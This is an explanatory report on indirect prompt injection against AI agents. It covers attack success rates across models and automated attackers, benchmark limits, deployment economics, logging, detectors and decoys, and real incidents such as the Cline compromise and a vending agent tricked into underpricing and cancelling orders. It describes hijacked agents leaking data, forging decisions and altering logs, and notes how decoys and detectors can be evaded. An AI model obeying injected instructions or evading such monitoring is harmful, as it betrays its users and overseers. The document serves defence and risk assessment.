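The attack success rate for one attempt is the share of single attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate for *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts does. A scenario is a fixed situation, such as an assistant with certain tools, a user's request and a harm that the attacker wants to cause. If every attempt has the same probability of success *p* and the attempts are independent, the rate for *k* attempts is:

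1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Measured rates are often lower than the formula predicts. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on an indirect-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, where the formula gives 3.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, where the formula gives 37.6%. Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, but it cannot explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single-attempt rate of 0.15% for Opus 5 would also round to 0.2%, and the formula would then give 2.2%.

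The formula overestimates the risk when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 scenarios, two of which fall to every attack and 98 to none. The success rate is 2% whether the attacker makes one attempt or 15. If each scenario instead had a 2% chance of falling to each attempt, 15 attempts would break about 26 of them. In general, when scenario *i* has its own rate *pᵢ*, the correct figure for *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all the scenarios. That curve flattens as *pᵢ* rises, so the average cannot exceed the formula's result for the average rate.

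Anthropic's July coding test shows this clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%). If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have been broken, but only 13 were. The formula becomes less accurate as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that earlier model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula gives 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

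The formula can also be too low, because an attacker may learn from failed attempts. Kurakin and colleagues ran attacking agents against Gemini 4 Argon, and the agents broke 13 of 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries. At a constant rate they would have broken about 26 after 320 queries, but they broke 34. Since the formula can err in either direction, a deployer should look for measured rates at several numbers of attempts and use the formula only as a rough guide.

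### What the Gray Swan benchmark measures

Gray Swan built its benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public contests in which people tried to inject instructions into leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use (operating a computer through its screen). The attackers tried to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting data or making a payment.

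The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5 was 4.8%, more than double the model's July figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, reports results on a similar set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Source of the figure | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Formula's answer for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
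| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September | not stated | 27.0% | |
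| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September | not stated | 8.5% | |

Comparisons between companies are rough because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections aimed at prompt injection, while OpenAI submitted a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Comparisons within one card are more reliable, and in those, both companies' newest models did much better than the previous ones.

In its September figures, Anthropic left out every model that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others. This makes the comparison fair, but the figures only show how well each model resists attacks written for other models, not attacks tailored to it.

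The companies also differ in whether they report the share of attacks that succeed or the share that a model resists. OpenAI reports the share resisted. In its internal tests of indirect injection, that share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The share that succeeded therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is easy to miss in the resistance figures.

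### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic's July card also reports a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, with ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without protections, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 11 scenarios. No attempt succeeded when auto mode was scanning incoming text and checking the agent's actions.

If no attack succeeds in testing, the result only sets an upper limit on the true success rate, as with failed attempts to reproduce a report. For zero successes in 129 independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit is about 2.3%, or one in 43, because an attacker with that success rate would still fail in all 129 about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

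Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower this limit to about 0.23% if attempts at the same scenario were independent, but the coding test suggests they are not. The 2.3% limit also holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations in which the agent will work. Anthropic chose its scenarios by hand, so another deployer's risk could be higher.

The September card reports a repeat of the browser test on 110 scenarios. Fable 5.1 with auto mode again had no failures, which gives an upper limit of 2.7% on its failure rate. Anthropic's testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then replayed them against the newer ones. One attack got past auto mode in a session with Claude Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, after the product had handed the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

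### Why one model has so many rates

The strength of the attacker makes the largest difference. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, training and human advice. In September, Gray Swan also tried a new version of Shade, which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | New attacker | New attacker, incoming text scanned |
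|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These rates are per attempt. Even with scanning, the new attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of them against Fable 5.1.

Anthropic describes this as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and each failed attempt could expose them.

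The difference between human and automated attackers can be just as large. OpenAI compared GPT-Red, the attacking model it uses in training, with human testers on a set of indirect-injection scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers succeeded in 13%.

The product around the model also affects the risk. Anthropic's products pass some requests to an older model when a classifier suspects misuse in cybersecurity or biology. In the test with the new attacker, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among those requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted requests, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. A deployer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would still be exposed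 to the weaknesses of Opus 4.8.

Results for one kind of work are also a poor guide to results for another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with 200 attempts and safeguards on. By September, the order had reversed in the tests with the earlier version of Shade, where attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time in coding and 0.07% in computer use. Yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use.

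Test errors can also change the measured risk. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled as not using extended reasoning had used it. In July, Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 in computer use without extended reasoning. The September card gives 3.57%, although that test also included the switch to older models.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, but the article notes that the zero result holds only with auto mode on. Newer models do resist these attacks better. VentureBeat reported that successful attempts on the browser test without protections had fallen from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Two months later, the figure for Opus 5 was 3.70%. OpenAI has also made rapid progress since December 2025, when, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as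 ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

The security expert Bruce Schneier read the Opus 5 results differently. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) wrote that prevention "is impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind the impossibility claim concerned jailbreaking, and that a different architecture might avoid the problem. The point about architecture is fair, because the known impossibility proofs all depend on conditions that a future design might not meet. But a firm deploying a current model has to do so without a guarantee against prompt injection, because no developer can offer one.

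Adaptive tests give a more practical reason for doubt. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any non-Claude model in Anthropic's September comparison, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) then tested agents built on the same model. Three earlier kinds of automated attack succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while the paper's own system, also called ASPIRE, succeeded in up to 54.1% of its tests, at a cost of $2 or less for each vulnerability it found.

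ASPIRE does better because it searches the whole agent for weak points. The earlier methods refine the wording of an attack on a fixed task, whereas ASPIRE also searches for which harm to aim for and where to plant the text. Adding a model-level defence did not help much. On one set of environments, ASPIRE's success rate fell from 52.4% without a defence to 51.0% with MELON, 45.9% with spotlighting and 42.0% with PIGuard.

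Most of the ASPIRE researchers work at Google, so this was not an outside test, but they had no obvious reason to make Google's model look weak. A stronger objection is that ASPIRE has advantages most attackers lack. Because it is built for developers, it starts with a description of the agent's tools and writes both the user's harmless request and the attack. An outsider cannot choose what an employee asks for, but someone who buys the same email assistant can learn what tools it has, and a request to summarise the morning's mail is easy to guess.

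Attackers can sometimes succeed without full knowledge of the target. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, without giving GPT-Red full details of Vendy's model and software. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

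"Nearly solved" fairly describes how the best current products handle attacks written for older models, but it is wrong about attackers who can practise on the product itself. The claim would be more convincing if attack success rates stayed near zero for several months while outside testers trained new attacks on the finished product with all its protections on.

### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

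Even with an accurate benchmark rate, the firm would not know how often attacks on its own assistant will succeed. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system.

One reason is the mix of attacks. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models, so they are probably stronger than most injections that reach the firm by chance. But they are probably weaker than an email tuned to the firm's own assistant. The firm's true rate depends on how many attackers of each kind it faces, which no benchmark can measure.

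Simulations can also leave out parts of the surrounding system that affect whether an attack works. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 attack routes against coding agents that automatically review changes proposed by outsiders on GitHub. In real, temporary projects, 14 of the routes worked. The study then ran the same routes through three simulators from earlier research. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed ten of the 14 working attacks and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. The other two missed all 14.

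Those two simulators still matched the real outcome about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for AgentDojo, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. The researchers do not consider this a fault in the simulators, which were not designed for this setting. But a firm relying on such a test could have approved an agent that outsiders could hijack.

In the same study, the researchers ran each attack scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result. In a system like that, a success rate of 20% means that one attack in five works every time. An attacker who finds it can keep using it until somebody changes the system.

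Attackers add to the clustering because someone whose email has worked once will probably send it again, to the same firm and to other customers of the same product. A firm might go two years without an incident and then have 20 in a week, so a quiet period is weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

### Expected loss for the email assistant

A rough calculation can still help the firm decide whether to deploy, as long as the firm treats the success rate as uncertain. The firm's expected yearly loss is *N* × *p* × *L*, where *N* is the number of attacks in a year, *p* is the share that succeed and *L* is the average loss from a successful attack.

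All the inputs except the success rates are invented. The firm receives an attack every other day, so *N* is 182.5. A successful attack sends private files to an outsider and costs $200,000. With containment, the assistant can send outsiders only files they are already allowed to see, and the average loss falls to $5,000, mostly for investigating the incident and correcting false messages. The first two rates in the table are the July benchmark results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The third, included as a pessimistic case, is the result for Opus 5 against the new coding attacker with scanning on.

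| Success rate | Expected yearly loss without containment | Expected yearly loss with containment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $73,000 | $1,800 |
| 3.1% | $1.1 million | $28,000 |
| 18.2% | $6.6 million | $166,000 |

With containment, the model with the 3.1% attack success rate costs the firm less than the 0.2% model does without it. The firm can also be surer of the containment than of the 0.2% rate, because it can test the mail server's rules by submitting tool calls by hand but has no way to verify the rate. The table assumes that the containment covers every route out. If the firm has missed one, a successful attack through that route still costs $200,000.

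An average also may not show how bad a single year could be. At a success rate of 0.2%, if the attacks are independent, the firm has about a 31% chance of at least one successful attack in a year, which would cost it $200,000 or more. Suppose instead that one attacker sends the same email all year, and there is a 0.2% chance that this email always works. The average number of successes is the same, but they would all come in the same year. Repeated thefts of the same files would do less damage than the first, but the total could still be far more than the firm had planned for.

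Because the rate is so uncertain, it is often more useful to ask how high it could go before the assistant stopped being worth having. If the assistant is worth *B* dollars a year, the break-even rate is:

*p* = *B* / (*N* × *L*)

Suppose the assistant saves $400,000 a year in staff time without containment and $300,000 with it, because employees have to approve some of the replies. The break-even rate is 1.1% without containment and 33% with it.

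The uncontained assistant is a poor bet because it is worth having only if the true rate is below 1.1%, and the published rates for current models fall both above and below that. The contained assistant would still be worth having at the pessimistic rate of 18.2%, but not at 91%, the rate the same attacker reached against Opus 5 with scanning off. The firm should therefore keep the scanning as well.

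A high break-even rate also reduces the number of tests needed. To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1.1%, the firm would need about 270 independent scenarios with no successful attack. Showing that the rate is below 33% would take only eight. In practice, the firm should run many more than eight, with testers who are free to adapt, because a small test covers few of the ways people use the assistant.

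### When to deploy, restrict, refuse or withdraw

A firm should not base the decision on expected loss alone. If a single theft of customer files could close the firm, it has to make that theft impossible before it considers anything else, even if the expected loss is low.

The firm can reasonably deploy the assistant if it meets these conditions:

- It could survive the worst harm that one successful attack can do with the containment in place.
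- The break-even rate is well above the rates that adaptive attackers have reached against similar products.
- Someone has tested the assistant as the firm will run it, with its own tools, permissions and safeguards, and with any older model that may answer in place of the main one.

If the assistant fails one of these conditions, the firm should first look for a permission it can remove. Most of the loss in the example comes from combining file search with outside mail. If the firm stops the assistant from attaching files to outside messages, employees have to attach them by hand but keep the summaries and drafts. The firm should compare the staff time each permission saves with the loss it adds, because an assistant that is valuable overall can still have a permission that adds more loss than the time it saves is worth.

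When an action is too useful to remove, the usual restriction is to require a person's approval. TechRepublic recommends keeping approval mandatory for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. In most offices, these are rare enough for a reviewer to consider each request carefully.

A firm should refuse to deploy an assistant when the job requires the dangerous permission and ordinary software cannot check the action. Suppose a department wants the assistant to read suppliers' emails, update their bank details and pay their invoices without human involvement. The new account number can come only from the email, so the software cannot distinguish a false number from a real one. A lower attack success rate would not make this acceptable, because a single successful attack could redirect a very large payment. The firm should refuse unless the department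 agrees to confirm changes of bank details by phone.

The firm should write down in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant and who has the authority to switch it off. Otherwise it will have to argue about both during an incident, when departments that rely on the assistant have a strong reason to keep it running. It should withdraw the affected permissions at once if any of these things happen:

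- An attack causes a harm that the containment was supposed to rule out. The firm's estimate of $5,000 per success is then wrong, along with every figure based on it.
- A tool call that the software used to reject now goes through, for example after an update.
- Testers reach a success rate above the break-even rate against the same product with the same protections.
- The number of attacks rises too far. At a success rate of 18.2%, the contained assistant stops being worth its cost at about 330 attacks a year, less than twice the present number.
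- The developer changes the model, or the rules for passing requests to another model, and nobody has repeated the tests.

After a change of model, the firm may need to suspend only the riskiest permissions for a few days while it repeats the tests. After a real theft, it should switch off file search and sending immediately. It can keep the read-only summaries if they run separately and the attack did not touch them. If it cannot tell how the attacker got the files out, it should take the whole assistant offline until it finds out, because any permission left on could be the one the attacker used.

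## Watching for attacks and responding to them

The invented firm can restore its assistant sooner after an attack if its records show what happened. An ordinary mail log would record that the assistant sent a contract to an outside address, but not which incoming email led the assistant to send it or who else received that email.

### What to log

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need after someone has compromised an agent. Their list adds the origin of each piece of content and every change to the agent's memory, meaning notes that it saves and reads again in later sessions. For the email assistant, the most useful records are these:

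| Record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received and produced | Whether an injection was in the context, and what the model did next |
| Source and version of each piece of content | Which email or file carried the injection, and where else to look for it |
| Tool calls, with their arguments, their results and the account used | What the attacker read, changed or sent |
| Refused and failed calls | What the attacker tried and could not do |
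| Reads and writes to memory and settings | Whether the injection can outlast the session |
| Approvals, with the text shown to the user | Whether a person agreed to the action, and on what information |

Investigators need the full input because the attacker's text may be in the context only briefly, and a web page can change after the agent has read it. A hijacked agent may also alter logs to hide its actions, so the firm should store the logs where the agent cannot write. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends hash-chained logs, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain.

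Pustozerova and colleagues also list the authentication tokens behind each call among the things to log. Logging an identifier for each token is safer, because anyone who read the log could use a token recorded there.

### What failed calls reveal

A successful theft can look like an ordinary reply, but early attempts tend to cause errors, such as a search of a folder that the assistant cannot open or a message that the mail server refuses. This is because an outsider usually does not know the assistant's tool names, its permissions or which addresses the mail server accepts. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so a firm that investigates failed calls may catch it before it works.

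The failures at Cline, a coding tool, happened about two weeks before the harm. Cline had set up an AI agent to sort new issues on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker could use the agent to plant files in a cache shared with the nightly release process, and so steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report.

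Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed at a clean-up step that produced no output. Legitimate runs very rarely fail this way. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. Khan could not confirm that the intruder had got in through the agent, but considered it the most obvious route.

Failed calls will not expose every attacker. Someone who has practised on a private copy of the product may make no errors on the real one, and an injection that the model does not follow produces no call.

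### The privacy cost of full logs

Full logs would be a second copy of the firm's correspondence. Six months of logs would hold about nine million incoming emails, which an attacker who reached the logs could read without using the assistant. Deleting the logs early would reduce that risk, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, may be too short to recognise an attack planted gradually.

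As a compromise, the firm could keep the full text of sessions in which the assistant sent or changed something, wrote to its memory, or made a call that failed. For other sessions, it could delete the text after a few weeks and keep only the sender, the time and a fingerprint of each email. If the firm later discovered an attack, it could use the fingerprints to find mailboxes that had received identical copies of the email, but not reworded ones.

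Only a few people should have access to the logs. If the firm analyses them with a language model, that model should have no tools, because the logs contain the attacker's text, which could hijack it too.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector scans all 50,000 of the firm's daily emails. It catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. With an attack every other day, it raises about 0.475 real alerts a day and 500 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If *b* is the share of emails that carry an attack, *d* is the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

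*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Because attacks are so rare, catching all of them instead of 95% would hardly change the result. Reducing the false-alarm rate changes it a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 5 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | about 1 in 2 |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, automatic blocking would stop about 173 attacks a year but also block 182,500 legitimate emails. Human review would not work either. Reviewing 500 alerts a day at three minutes each would take 25 hours of work daily, and reviewers who see 1,000 harmless messages for every attack will probably start dismissing alerts unread.

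At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one person could check the day's alerts in about a quarter of an hour. Automatic blocking would still lose about 1,800 legitimate emails a year, so the software should hold flagged messages for review instead of deleting them.

Even a detector with many false alarms can trigger an automatic response if the response causes little disruption. For example, the software could send each flagged email to the separate model without tools. Employees would still get a summary but would have to write any reply themselves. Automatic blocking is better suited to clear rule violations that the software can detect without interpreting the text, such as a message to a forbidden address.

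Before relying on a detector, the firm should run it for a week on its own mail without acting on the results. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 350,000 emails would produce about 35 false alerts, few enough to check by hand. The firm should also expect the detector to miss about nine attacks a year.

### Decoys and unusual sequences

To get fewer false alarms, the firm can watch for events that almost never happen in legitimate work. One way is to plant a honeytoken, an item that nobody has a reason to use. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), the original types were fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The firm might add a fake customer file with an invented account number, and have its mail server raise an alert if that number appears in an outgoing message. An alert whenever the assistant opened the file would be less reliable, because an ordinary search could return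 it.

An attacker can evade this check by having the assistant encode the file before sending it. Some decoy documents instead contact their owner's server when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this method fails when the reader is offline or when a service strips active content from the document. Such stripping typically happens before a language model reads a document.

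*Beyond Pattern Matching* describes decoy tools, which appear in the agent's tool list under names that suggest administrator access. No legitimate task needs them, so the paper treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, with "one hundred percent precision". This is too strong, since a model can pick the wrong tool by mistake, and a curious employee can ask for one. Even so, these calls should be rare enough for the firm to investigate every one. The paper's software comes with five published default names, which deployers should change so that attackers don't know which tools to avoid.

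Decoys are most useful against an intruder who takes everything within reach. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, expects a fast, indiscriminate agent to set off decoys that a careful person would pass by. But attackers' agents can also be careful. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues for spotting them, and in 19% when it did not.

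The firm can also watch for unusual sequences of individually normal actions. The assistant often reads outside mail, searches files and writes to new addresses, but it should rarely do all three when an employee has asked only for a summary. The firm could raise an alert only when this sequence follows an email that the detector has flagged. If that happens by chance after 1% of wrongly flagged emails, the 500 false alerts a day would fall to five.

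The number of real alerts falls too, because the sequence occurs only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. At the 3.1% success rate used earlier, about five detected attacks a year would produce the sequence, and about one alert in 340 would be real. Each real alert would be urgent, but most alerts would be real only if the firm used a much rarer signal, such as the decoy account number being sent outside the firm.

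### Attacks in the wild

The most detailed public evidence on real attacks comes from Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 study of GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 48 million items, including comments, from an archive going back to August 2025. They then used a program to search for text hidden from human readers and found some in 4.9 million items.

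Two language models picked out hidden text that seemed to address AI agents. The researchers removed passages that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They confirmed 2,281 cases:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
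| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Attacks were therefore rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but many were carefully aimed. Of the 43, 24 targeted a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's configuration. In 19 attacks, the aim was to steal secrets such as access tokens. In another 16, it was to use the agent for an unrelated task, such as promoting the attacker's own projects. In the other eight, it was to forge the agent's decision, for example by having it report that an issue had passed a check.

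These figures are a lower bound because the study left out instructions in plain view. They also don't show whether any attack succeeded. Some of the attacks may have been security research, since six were designed to send data to services that researchers often use to prove an exploit works.

The study also has a real example of the false-alarm problem. Before the manual review, the models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The models had classed the other 11 attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. If attacks on the invented firm were as rare as those on GitHub, even its detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would raise about 350 false alerts for each real one.

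Studies of the open web have found a similar mix of motives. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and added results from two internet-scanning services. They confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many of the injections were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate a reputation. The 13 models tested followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time.

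Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, with a few crude attempts to steal or destroy data. Its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both web studies began by searching for known phrases, so they could have missed attacks worded differently.

An injection can also come from a supplier the deployer trusts. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud service had answered a developer's ordinary requests with instructions for the developer's AI agent to provide the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the agent's own instructions, among other things. Alibaba called this a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. Nothing published shows that any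 agent handed over the data. The response carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's service, so a filter that accepted all content from known suppliers would have let it through.

None of these studies covers private email, so the firm can learn little from them about how many attacks to expect. Pustozerova and colleagues note that documented attacks on working AI systems are still few, and that attackers mostly prefer cheaper, more reliable methods such as phishing.

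Security companies do see private traffic, but their counts are weaker evidence. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about that share even if there were no attacks. A constant false-alarm rate could not explain the fivefold rise, but a change in the detector or the mix of customers could.

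Outsiders can examine Nakibly and Babo's published findings, but they usually cannot examine the flagged text behind these figures. A company that sells protection also has a commercial interest in a high count. Such figures may be a reason for a firm to check its own logs more closely, but they do not show how often real attacks occur.

### Stopping the agent and preserving evidence

Suppose the firm's mail server detects the decoy account number in a message to a stranger and raises an alert. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, observes that ordinary response plans are designed for software that behaves predictably, flaws that someone can patch, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs. The firm therefore needs a separate plan for the assistant.

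An operator responding to an attack should first stop the agent, including any scheduled jobs and queued messages, and block its outgoing traffic. The operator should pause the session instead of shutting it down, since a shutdown could erase the context. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) offers a choice between disabling tools and returning to an earlier model. For an injection, disabling tools is better because the earlier model may be easier to hijack.

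Next, the firm should revoke every credential the agent could use and check that each one has stopped working. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), for example, reports that the company began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. A management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought it had finished.

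The exposed token still worked, and eight days later the attacker used it to publish the altered version, which stayed available for about eight hours. The only change was that it installed another, harmless program. Cline now tests the old credential directly instead of relying on the management page.

The firm should then copy the transcripts, tool calls, memory and settings to protected storage before anyone cleans up. It should also record the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools, because investigators will need them to reproduce the attack. An agent can leave a lot of evidence, and the SANS Institute says responders should be able to turn tens of thousands of items into a single timeline within days.

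### Removing what the attacker left

Once the firm has identified the malicious email, it should find every mailbox, shared folder and agent that received it. The attacker may have sent reworded copies, so the firm should search for the sender, any links and the address that received the data, as well as the exact text. It should also check summaries and forwarded messages that might repeat the instructions.

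It should then quarantine every copy. On GitHub, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact on 10 November 2026, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not remove its text, so an agent can still read it.

The next step is to clear the agent's memory. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that malicious text in memory can affect how an agent handles harmless requests in later sessions, because many agents treat anything they have saved as trustworthy. Replacing the model would leave this text in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rebuilding everything the agent can change, including its settings and stored summaries, from protected copies known to be good. The firm should use copies made before the malicious email arrived, not just before the alert.

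The firm can then restore its own data. It should recover deleted mail from backups. If the assistant could edit invoices, contact details or other records, the firm should compare them with earlier versions. Cline audited every release published during the exposure, comparing its npm packages file by file with the source code. The firm will find little published research to guide it at this stage. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the literature on attacks against agents, and only two dealt with recovery.

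### Telling those affected and retesting

The firm cannot get back a file that has reached an outsider, so it has to explain to the people the file concerns what information leaked and what they can do about it. It should also warn anyone who received a false message in an employee's name. Cline set a useful example in its notice by naming the affected version, giving commands for removing the unwanted program, and telling users of its other products that they did not need to act. Legal reporting deadlines may already be running, so the firm should involve its lawyers as soon as it confirms the attack.

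Before restoring the assistant, the firm should submit the harmful tool call by hand and confirm that the software now rejects it. Microsoft points out that a model may react differently to the same prompt the next day, so the firm should also repeat the attack many times with varied wording. It should return permissions in stages, starting with read-only summaries, then adding file search and finally sending.

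### Closing an incident whose cause remains

Gavish (2026) of Google writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. If the firm waited for a model that could not be hijacked, it would never close an incident. It can instead keep one record for the incident and another for the remaining risk, as a developer does for an instance of a flaw and its class.

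The firm can close the incident record when it has met these conditions:

- The route that caused the harm no longer works, even when someone submits the tool call by hand.
- Every exposed credential has failed a direct test.
- The firm has quarantined the copies it found, rebuilt the agent's memory and settings, and checked the data the agent could change.
- The people affected have the information they need.
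- The attack and several variations are part of the tests that the firm runs after every update.

The risk record stays open, with a named owner and a date for the next review. The firm should use the incident to update its estimates of how many attacks it receives, how often they succeed and what each one costs. If the new figures put the assistant above its break-even rate, the firm should keep the riskiest permissions off even after the incident response ends. Cline went further and removed its issue-sorting agent.

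## Reporting and publishing a flaw that has no fix

Once a finder has reported an attack on the email assistant, the finder and the developer have to decide when to make it public. With an ordinary bug, they usually wait for the patch. No patch will remove the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in the mail it reads, so waiting for one would keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Publishing straight away is also risky, because attackers could use the method before deployers have had time to protect themselves.

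### Where coordinated disclosure breaks down

Prompt injection causes some trouble at every step of the usual routine:

| Step | Ordinary bug | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells the vendor how to trigger the bug | The finder may not know whether to tell the product's vendor or the model's maker |
| Confirmation | The developer repeats the steps and sees the bug | The attack may work once in 50 attempts, or the developer may call it a known issue |
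| Remedy | The developer repairs the cause | The developer repairs the surrounding software or blocks the wording, and the cause remains |
| End of the wait | The patch comes out, or the deadline passes | Only a deadline can end the wait |
| Publication | The advisory names a safe version | No version is safe from the whole class |
| Protection | Deployers install the update | Deployers may also have to change permissions and workflows themselves |

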